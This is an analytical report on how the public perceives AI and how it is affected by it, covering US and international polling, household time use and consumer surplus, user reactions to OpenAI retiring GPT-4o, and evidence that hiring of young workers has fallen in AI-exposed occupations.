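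The gap between what people expect AI to do in general and what they expect it to do to them is widest on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but 69% of employed people were not so concerned or not concerned at all that it would make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

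Both answers could be correct, though some of this may be wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine workers in ten would have been right not to worry about their own. The two questions also went to different groups. Everyone, including students and job seekers, answered the one about opportunities, while only people with jobs answered the one about their own. If firms kept their staff but stopped hiring beginners, both groups would have reason for the outlook they reported. Members of Generation Z, many of whom are looking for their first job, were the most pessimistic about opportunities, at 81%.

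Even so, workers have become less confident about their jobs. The share concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The share is higher when the question also covers reduced hours. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI, 41% were not worried and 30% were not working. Among adults with jobs, about 41% were worried. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

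### What the wording does to the numbers

One poll found that 65% of Americans think AI is bad and another found that 39% do, but most of the difference comes from the answers people could choose. Marquette Law School asked voters whether AI's development is good or bad for society, with no other options, and 65% chose bad, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026 whether the benefits or the costs of AI were greater, and 57% said the costs, according to The Washington Times (2026). Gallup, Pew and Annenberg let people say that the good and the harm are about equal.

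| What people judged | "Equal" offered | Negative | Positive | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad or good for society | No | 65% | 35% | Pluribus News |
| Bad or good for society | No | 57% | 42% | The Pulse of NH |
| Costs or benefits greater | No | 57% | 34% | The Washington Times |
| More harm or more good in daily life | No | 55% | 34% | Quinnipiac University |
| Effect on society over 20 years | Yes | 40% | 16% | Pew Research Center |
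| Effect on the US over 10 years | Yes | 39% | 18% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| More harm or more good | Yes | 39% | 9% | Gallup |

The negative share is 39% or 40% in all three polls that offer a middle answer, and 55% or more in those that don't. The positive share drops even further when people can say "equal". If Pew's and ABC's respondents had the same views, about 17% of adults would move from the middle to "bad" if they had to choose, and about 26% to "good". These figures are rough because the polls' dates and time spans differ. They suggest that the public includes a solid block of opponents, few enthusiasts, and a large ambivalent group that leans slightly towards AI when it has to choose.

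Differences in who was polled explain less. Marquette and the ABC partnership offered nearly the same two answers, yet their results differed by eight points. Marquette interviewed voters, while ABC interviewed all adults. Voters tend to be older, and older people in the ABC poll were less negative than the young, so polling only voters should have lowered Marquette's figure, not raised it. The gap may come from timing or from how each pollster reached people.

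### Outside the United States

Many countries don't share Americans' gloom about AI. The polling company Ipsos has tracked attitudes to AI since 2022 and now covers 32 countries. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous about it.

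Ipsos found that, on average, 54% of people said products and services using AI had already changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five. As in the United States, more people expected change than said they had already felt it. The 54% is much higher than Quinnipiac's 21%, even though Ipsos used strong wording in earlier rounds, asking people whether they agreed that AI products "have profoundly changed my daily life" (quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than choosing the top option on a four-point scale. "Products and services using AI" could also include a video site's recommendations, and the five years before 2026 include a period before ChatGPT existed.

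Even in Malaysia, where people are optimistic about AI, they judge its effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on the country. In the Ipsos survey, 82% of Malaysians said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with a worldwide average of 62%, and 70% saw more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026). They were less certain that AI would improve the job market and the national economy.

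Ipsos finds that almost as many people are excited about AI as nervous about it, and that they are often the same people. In Pew's survey, such people can answer "equally concerned and excited", as 37% of Americans do. Ipsos argues that people's existing attitudes toward their economy and politics shape what they think of AI. If that is right, people in one country could welcome a technology that people in another find threatening, even if it arrived in both at the same speed.

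### Experience or news

The timing of the first rise in concern suggests that news caused it. Pew recorded most of the increase among people over 30 between 2021 and 2023, and Ipsos found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change afterward. Only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so most of the people who became more concerned in those years cannot have been reacting to their own use of it. Quinnipiac's figures for 2025 and 2026 are also evidence against experience as the cause of concern, because expected harm rose by 11 points in a year when felt impact did not rise.

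People who use AI most are the least negative about it. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. More than half of the non-users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it also avoid it. In June 2025, 77% of voters who thought AI was bad for society used it rarely or never, according to Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*.

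Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Between the two rounds, the gap in opinion between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points to 25. But Annenberg regrouped people each time by their use in the past month, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. People who grew more negative about AI and stopped using it would have moved into the non-user group, widening the gap even if using AI had reassured nobody. Overall, 42% were negative about AI in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that chance could explain.

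The calm of heavy users does not prove that they understand AI better. Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, and its *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ognyanova, as saying that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". Concern was also higher among adults who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% of whom were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

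Young adults' views of AI are the hardest to explain by news alone. They are the most likely to say AI has already changed their lives, and their opinion of it has worsened while that of older people has mostly held steady. Pew, Gallup and ABC all found young adults at least as negative as older people, and 65% of adults under 30 told ABC's pollsters that AI was bad for society, though views in CBS News's September poll did not closely follow age. Many young adults are still studying or applying for a first job, which gives them personal reasons for concern. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. But young adults also hear more about AI than any other age group, with 89% having heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 69% of people over 64. The most likely explanation is that news and expectation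 produced most of the concern among Americans over 30, while younger people's concern also comes partly from their own experience. If so, employment records should show that young people in occupations exposed to AI are having more trouble starting their careers.

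## Daily routines, habit and dependence

Altman's claim that "wonders become routine" can be read in two ways. AI may have changed most people's days so little that they had hardly anything to get used to, or it may have changed them a great deal and people stopped noticing. Altman gives some support to each reading. He wrote that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it", and in the same essay that most people are not "talking to AI all day". The difference matters for his forecast. If people have already adapted to a large change, the calm since 2022 is evidence that they can absorb more. Otherwise, it is almost no guide to how they would respond to a bigger change.

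### How people stop noticing

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening. People who move next to a railway line notice every train in the first week and few of them by the third month. A shifting baseline is a change in what people compare the present with. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so none of them saw how far the stocks had fallen over a century. Similarly, a student who started university in 2024 can't report that chatbots changed how she writes university essays, because she never wrote one before they existed.

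If people's idea of normal shifts as their routines change, their survey answers about AI's effect on daily life will depend on how fast their routines have changed lately and hardly at all on the total change. Suppose AI alters g more hours of a person's weekly routine each year, and each year her idea of normal moves a fraction λ of the way toward her actual routine. If she feels a gap of d hours this year, she will feel (1 − λ)d + g next year, and the gap settles at d = g/λ. With g = 2 and λ = 0.5, she ends up feeling about four hours' worth of change, whether AI has altered ten hours of her week or thirty.

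The unchanged share of Americans who tell Quinnipiac that AI affects their daily lives a lot therefore fits both readings. Mowshowitz leans towards the view that little has changed, because he thinks people are "used to" AI only in the sense that they mostly ignore it. In his view, busy people take a few easy gains and don't notice how much is left. OpenAI similarly conceded in November 2025 that the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it is "immense". Choosing between the readings requires evidence about what people do with their time, what they would want in return for giving AI up, and how they react when they lose access to it.

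### Where the time went

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) draws on Comscore browsing records from computers owned by more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households agreed to be tracked in return for incentives such as free software. By the last quarter of 2024, 16.3% of them had used ChatGPT at least once on these computers. ChatGPT took up 0.40% of all browsing time, or about 14 seconds of each hour online, up from 0.14% a year earlier. If the households that had tried it browsed as much as the rest, they spent about a minute and a half of each hour online using it.

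Little had changed for the average household by the end of 2024. These figures are a minimum, because Comscore's data leave out phones and many more people have started using chatbots since.

The economists also wanted to know how ChatGPT affected the households that adopted it. Comparing them directly with other households could mislead, because someone who loses a job, for example, may start writing cover letters with ChatGPT and also start browsing differently for reasons unrelated to AI. The economists therefore scored each household by the share of its browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that it spent on sites whose main activities a chatbot could take over. These sites include Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, but not Facebook or Netflix. They then used the score as an instrument, counting only the part of adoption that 2021 browsing predicted.

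A household one standard deviation higher on the score was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing had grown about 4% more since 2022. If all of that extra growth came from the few households that adopted ChatGPT because of a higher score, each of them must have increased its leisure browsing by a factor of about 4.5 on the central estimate. Time on productive sites, which include search, shopping, education and ChatGPT itself, did not change. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks at home, and that people spent the time it freed on leisure.

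That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1-fold to 18-fold. Productive browsing did not fall, so the extra leisure minutes must have come from phones, television or something else that Comscore does not record. The economists inferred the doubling of efficiency from a model of how households divide their time, without observing what households got done. The base year is also a problem, because a household with a child in remote schooling in 2021 would have scored high and might have browsed more for fun by 2024 even without ChatGPT. The economists controlled for the mix of topics and found no divergence in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

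Some smaller findings are easier to believe, at least in direction. Adopters spent a smaller share of their browsing on search and news sites and a larger share on games. In the half-hours around a ChatGPT visit, 80% of browsing time went to productive sites, compared with about 55% for similar households that never used it, and visits to education and job-search sites were unusually common. People seem to have used ChatGPT much more during homework and job hunting than during entertainment.

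At work, AI may be saving people time that does not show up in their output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, conducted for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Workers estimated how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took and how much they produced compared with before AI. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger gains in output (the correlation was 0.008), which suggests that they did not use the time to produce more.

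Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. By their own figures, though, the share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, roughly a third of the time saved. The rest presumably went into other tasks, though some of the reported savings may not be real, since people are poor judges of how long a task used to take. About half of the users reported almost no change in working time, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%. Managers might not notice even these larger savings if hours and output stayed the same. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same, but saving ten more percentage points of time was associated with an increase of less than half a point on a satisfaction scale from −5 to +5.

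### What people would have to be paid to stop

People who have stopped noticing AI might still hate to lose it. Economists can measure this directly through willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Multiplying the average by the number of users gives the consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson first put this surplus at $97 billion for American users of generative AI in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

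For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers in which the probability that a user accepts p dollars is Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The median valuation is exp(−α/β), the offer that a user has an even chance of accepting. The mean is the area under the curve showing the probability of refusal, up to $500.

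| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median payment to give up AI for a month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Mean payment | $98 | $124.50 |
| Adult users, as estimated | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median was far below the mean. In March 2026, half of users would have gone a month without any AI tool for less than $12, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has reorganised their lives. But 12% turned down even $500, and people like them account for most of the $172 billion. How often people used AI was the best predictor of the price they would accept. The median for frequent users was about $37 higher than for infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences.

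The trend favours the other reading. In a small survey in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of only 52 cents. The paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.40 in some places and $2.27 in another, but both are well above the 2024 figure. AI became harder to give up while the share of Americans who said it affected their lives a lot did not change, a pattern that a shifting baseline would produce.

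The growth in the total is less certain, because the user counts come from surveys taken several months before each wave. With the Real-Time Population Survey's shares for August 2025 and February 2026, the surplus would have grown by 36% instead of 48%, from about $132 billion to $179 billion. The prices are also hypothetical and come from people who take online surveys. The question is about one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A programmer might refuse $500 because her colleagues would pull ahead of her, but mind much less if they all stopped together.

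In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. Newcomers may have less use for AI than early users. Still, the average user did not value AI more after companies released several stronger models that spring.

### The Turing test came and went

For decades, passing the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, was the popular sign that AI had arrived. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a machine had passed. Each questioner chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to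 play a shy young person fluent in internet slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

OpenAI recalled that the aftermath brought some great new products, but that "not much about the world changed". This is the impression of one company that benefits from a calm story, but polls are consistent with it. Gallup found that Americans were less likely in 2025 than in 2023 to say that AI does more harm than good.

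People had expected this milestone to matter and then carried on, which is a good reason to doubt that famous milestones bring upheaval on the day a machine reaches them. But this silence is weak evidence for Altman's view that people can adapt to upheaval, because the result gave them nothing to adapt to. ChatGPT worked the same way the next morning, and its users already knew they were talking to a program. Shifting baselines probably contributed too. By 2025 people had been chatting with ChatGPT for more than two years, and a machine that could hold a conversation no longer surprised them. A machine that can pass for a person will change lives when somebody uses it to pose as one, in romance scams for instance, and then the evidence will be in fraud reports.

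### When OpenAI took a model away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Some users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, for example after months of adapting prompts and procedures to the way it behaved. About 27% described attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6% described both. Lai argues that OpenAI's refusal to let people choose turned private losses into a collective protest about users' rights, but posts collected at one moment can show only that the two kinds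 of language appeared together. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people write for effect when they post in public.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good six months later. OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice and said that it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even so, the second protest was larger than the first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting partly because they found the replacement cold. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement in February.

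Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% the way it responded, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu worked alone and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sort the posts, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

These protests are awkward evidence for a forecast about routine. The protesters had got so used to one of Altman's wonders that losing it felt like a bereavement, and a replacement that OpenAI considered better did not help. Their lives had changed a lot, as the second reading of his line implies. They were also very few, though the 0.1% figure makes them look rarer than they were, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers and most users could not have chosen it. Even so, 0.1%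 of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people a day. Nobody knows how many of them would have called the loss unmanageable, since the posts come from those who felt strongly enough to write.

The change also broke a working practice overnight, and it came from a company's product decision rather than a jump in what AI could do. Earlier closures of companion apps had upset their users in similar ways, but GPT-4o was part of a general-purpose service that most people used for searching and writing. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among GPT-5's improvements, so the company had set out to remove some of what the protesters mourned.

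### Emotional reliance

According to Pew Research Center, 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, or about one in five chatbot users, and 4% use them for companionship, or about one in twelve users.

The figures for teenagers are much higher, partly because of how the researchers asked. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons, while about a third had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including friendship, conversation practice and romance. That third is the better comparison with Pew's figure for adults, and it is still several times as large.

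In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time, the first two groups come to about 1.2 million people each, and the third to more than half a million. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially. Outsiders cannot check the estimates because only OpenAI has the conversations.

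None of these figures shows that chatbots cause distress or loneliness. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's survey of drug use and health, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in crisis among them. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. It is equally possible that an always-patient chatbot draws people away from friends, and a single survey would look the same in either case. Separating the two would take repeated measurements of the same people, starting before they used chatbots, or an experiment that assigned use at random. A count of what people typed in one week also doesn't show what they would have done without ChatGPT, such as calling a friend, calling a helpline or telling nobody.

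## Employment: stable totals and missing first jobs

National employment has grown since ChatGPT's release, and unemployment has risen about as much in occupations where AI can do little of the work as in those where it could do much of it. But in the second group, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties, and the shortfall was still growing in mid-2026. Difficulty finding work may be one reason young adults have become more negative about AI, though economists disagree about how much of the shortfall AI caused.

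### How an occupation can close to beginners without a layoff

Suppose an accounting office employs five seniors and two juniors. Both juniors leave during the year for better jobs, as juniors often do. The manager finds that the seniors can cover the routine checking and drafting with AI, so she does not replace the juniors. The office has gone from seven employees to five without dismissing anyone.

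If the office had kept hiring, two graduates would have taken the empty desks. One now works in a coffee shop and the other has started a master's degree. US statisticians count the first as employed and the second as outside the labour force, because the official measure generally treats people without work as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the previous four weeks. Nobody claims unemployment benefit, and the unemployment rate barely moves. Total employment is one person lower than if the office had kept hiring, but no one can observe that higher figure.

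If every accounting office did this at once, the drop would be obvious in any count of accountants. If one office in ten did it, junior posts would fall by 10%, but the total number of accountants would fall by only about 3%, which is easy to miss among the usual ups and downs.

Some employers gave a similar account at four roundtables that NPower, an American nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, helped to run in November 2025. NPower (2026) reported that they were not yet replacing junior workers with AI but were "hedging", because they did not know which roles AI would reshape and had fewer middle managers to coach new staff.

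### Sorting occupations by what AI could do

To look for this pattern in national data, economists rank occupations by AI exposure and compare workers near the top of the ranking with workers near the bottom. One widely used ranking, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, uses the US government's list of tasks in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that the model could speed up this much alone, plus half the share for which it would need extra software. If those shares are 30% and 40%, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

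A high score does not mean that AI will replace a worker, since halving the time a task takes could also make the worker more valuable. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to distinguishing these two outcomes. It sorts conversations with Claude by task and separates those in which people hand the task over from those in which they work through it with Claude.

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that the measures do not entirely agree. Several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on what people use it for. An economist who ranks occupations by use would put those clerks in the comparison group, and so would underestimate AI's effect if it were harming them.

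Let e be employment in the exposed occupations as a multiple of its November 2022 level, and let c be the same multiple for the less exposed ones. The exposed group's shortfall is 1 − e/c, the percentage by which its employment is below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The shortfall is AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and most of the dispute is about whether they would have.

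### Where the totals look normal

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, uses a dissimilarity index to measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. The Lab calculates it by adding up the size of the change in each occupation's share of the workforce, whether a rise or a fall, and halving the sum. If accountants fell from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses rose from 10% to 12% and all other shares stayed the same, the index would be 2%.

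If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk, but Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports a broadly stable labour market over the first 33 months after ChatGPT. The mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in the past, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), but the change had begun before AI was common at work. The pace resembled that of the years after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the internet did. The Yale Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

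This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the index does not account for age. If the accounting office had replaced its two juniors with two experienced accountants, the index would not have changed, and the graduates would still have had no entry-level jobs to apply for.

Unemployment figures also show little disruption. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research calculates that unemployment after 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In the Census Bureau's business survey, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

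A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is valuable because it links workers' actual use of AI to employment records, while most American studies look at occupations that could use it. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed people's tasks and how they divided their time, but it had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't can reveal harm to people in jobs, but not much about people who weren't hired.

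In November 2026, professional and business services, a broad category that includes law, accounting and much of the technology industry, employed 22.59 million people, 197,000 more than a year earlier. Richter (2026) reports in *Where Are the Jobs?* that the sector had hit its low point in October 2025. The much smaller information sector, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications, lost 109,000 jobs over the year and was back to its 2015 size. Richter attributes part of that loss to AI, but notes that many of the workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces the government classifies under another industry.

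### The graduates of summer 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu (2026) studied the group that a hiring freeze should hurt most, people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They used the Current Population Survey, which also supplies the official unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough firms were using AI for an effect to show.

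Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment, which followed its usual seasonal path and did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed", raised the rate by nearly two points, but the increase in 2026 was still not statistically significant.

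Their result is stronger evidence against a sudden collapse that summer than against a gradual decline. According to SIEPR, graduate unemployment had already risen to 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. If AI had contributed to that rise, data from the summers of 2024 and 2025 would already reflect some of its effect. Fairlie and Wu's measures would also miss both graduates in the accounting example, since one has a job and the other has gone back to school.

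### Fewer beginners on the payroll

The most detailed evidence that entry has narrowed comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Like the Budget Lab, they found no widespread displacement.

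Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). The economists found a 15% shortfall using data up to July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%. This older group is a useful check because a slump in demand for what an occupation produces should hurt experienced workers too.

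Much as in the accounting office, hiring of young workers slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Both hiring and departures have slowed for all ages since 2022, and young workers' departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI with those where they mostly work alongside it. For each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and almost unchanged among those over 40. Working alongside AI was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40 and no clear difference among the young. The economists call this age pattern their most direct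 evidence on mechanism.

They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, better than it replaces tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentorship. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge and little tacit knowledge. In their data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. That pattern was no longer significant once they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

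Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, and starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious link to exposure. ADP's salary figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed jobs, and cover only people who got hired. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by the exposure of their field of study and finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The salary and earnings findings are consistent if employers still pay junior analysts the going rate but hire fewer of them, and other graduates take lower-paid work.

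### Vacancies, white-collar jobs and longer searches

American white-collar employment has stopped growing since 2022. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5% fewer, than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

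This shortfall from the pre-pandemic trend includes the effects of everything that has happened since 2019, so it is weaker evidence about AI than the comparison by age. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. Their finding on job advertisements is more specific to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed.

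Europe has a similar shortage of openings. Coface, a French credit insurer, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs track vacancies registered with France's public employment service. According to IT-Online, they found that by the third quarter of 2026, an occupation with 10 percentage points more AI exposure had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch than less exposed occupations in the same sector. The figures were 10.8% for Germany and 10.2% for Sweden. AI exposure and vacancy growth were not significantly related before the launch, and the gap in France emerged in the third quarter of 2023.

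The French shortfall in vacancies is about as large for experienced people as for beginners, at 16% for jobs requiring more than four years' experience and 14% for those requiring less than one. The American payroll study finds no gap for experienced workers, but it measures employment rather than vacancies. When a company does not replace a senior employee who retires, there is one fewer vacancy, but the remaining senior staff keep their jobs. A fall in vacancies can therefore come years before any visible fall in employment. Vacancies can also fall because fewer people are changing jobs.

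UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, which relays a Fortune report on the American bank's research, reports that people who lost AI-exposed jobs from 2025 onwards searched about a month longer than others who had lost jobs, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Workers aged 35 and over whom the bank classed as likely displaced by AI needed about five extra weeks to return to full employment, compared with about three for younger workers. Experience may therefore protect people while they are employed but help them less after they lose a job.

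The survey that Goldman used has no question on whether AI caused a dismissal, so the bank inferred this from the occupation's exposure to AI, AI adoption in the industry and whether the employer had eliminated the position. It labelled the top 30% of cases "likely displaced". Some of those people must have lost their jobs for other reasons. The same label made no significant difference among people who lost jobs before 2023, which supports the bank's method.

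Few layoffs have been attributed to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 at American companies between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million dismissals by American employers in an ordinary month. In an OECD survey that People Matters also cites, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Among employers that made AI-related cuts, nearly half said younger workers had suffered more, and 9% said older or more experienced workers had.

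### Other reasons for weak hiring

The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause of the decline in entry-level hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations began to fall that year, also before the release. Brookings cites similar results by Morgan Frank and colleagues. In New York, entry-level postings fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). Only about one American firm in twenty was using AI in early 2024, so much of that drop must have had other causes.

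Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations by comparing employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusting for other differences between the occupations. They ran the test on firms that ADP had served since 2018 and on a larger set it had served since 2021.

| Adjustment for | Gap, firms since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms since 2021 (points) |
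| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates began to fall. Many of the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, have little AI exposure. The economists acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work. Rates probably explain part of the early drop in hiring, but they are a poor explanation for the gap's growth from 15% to 19% between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

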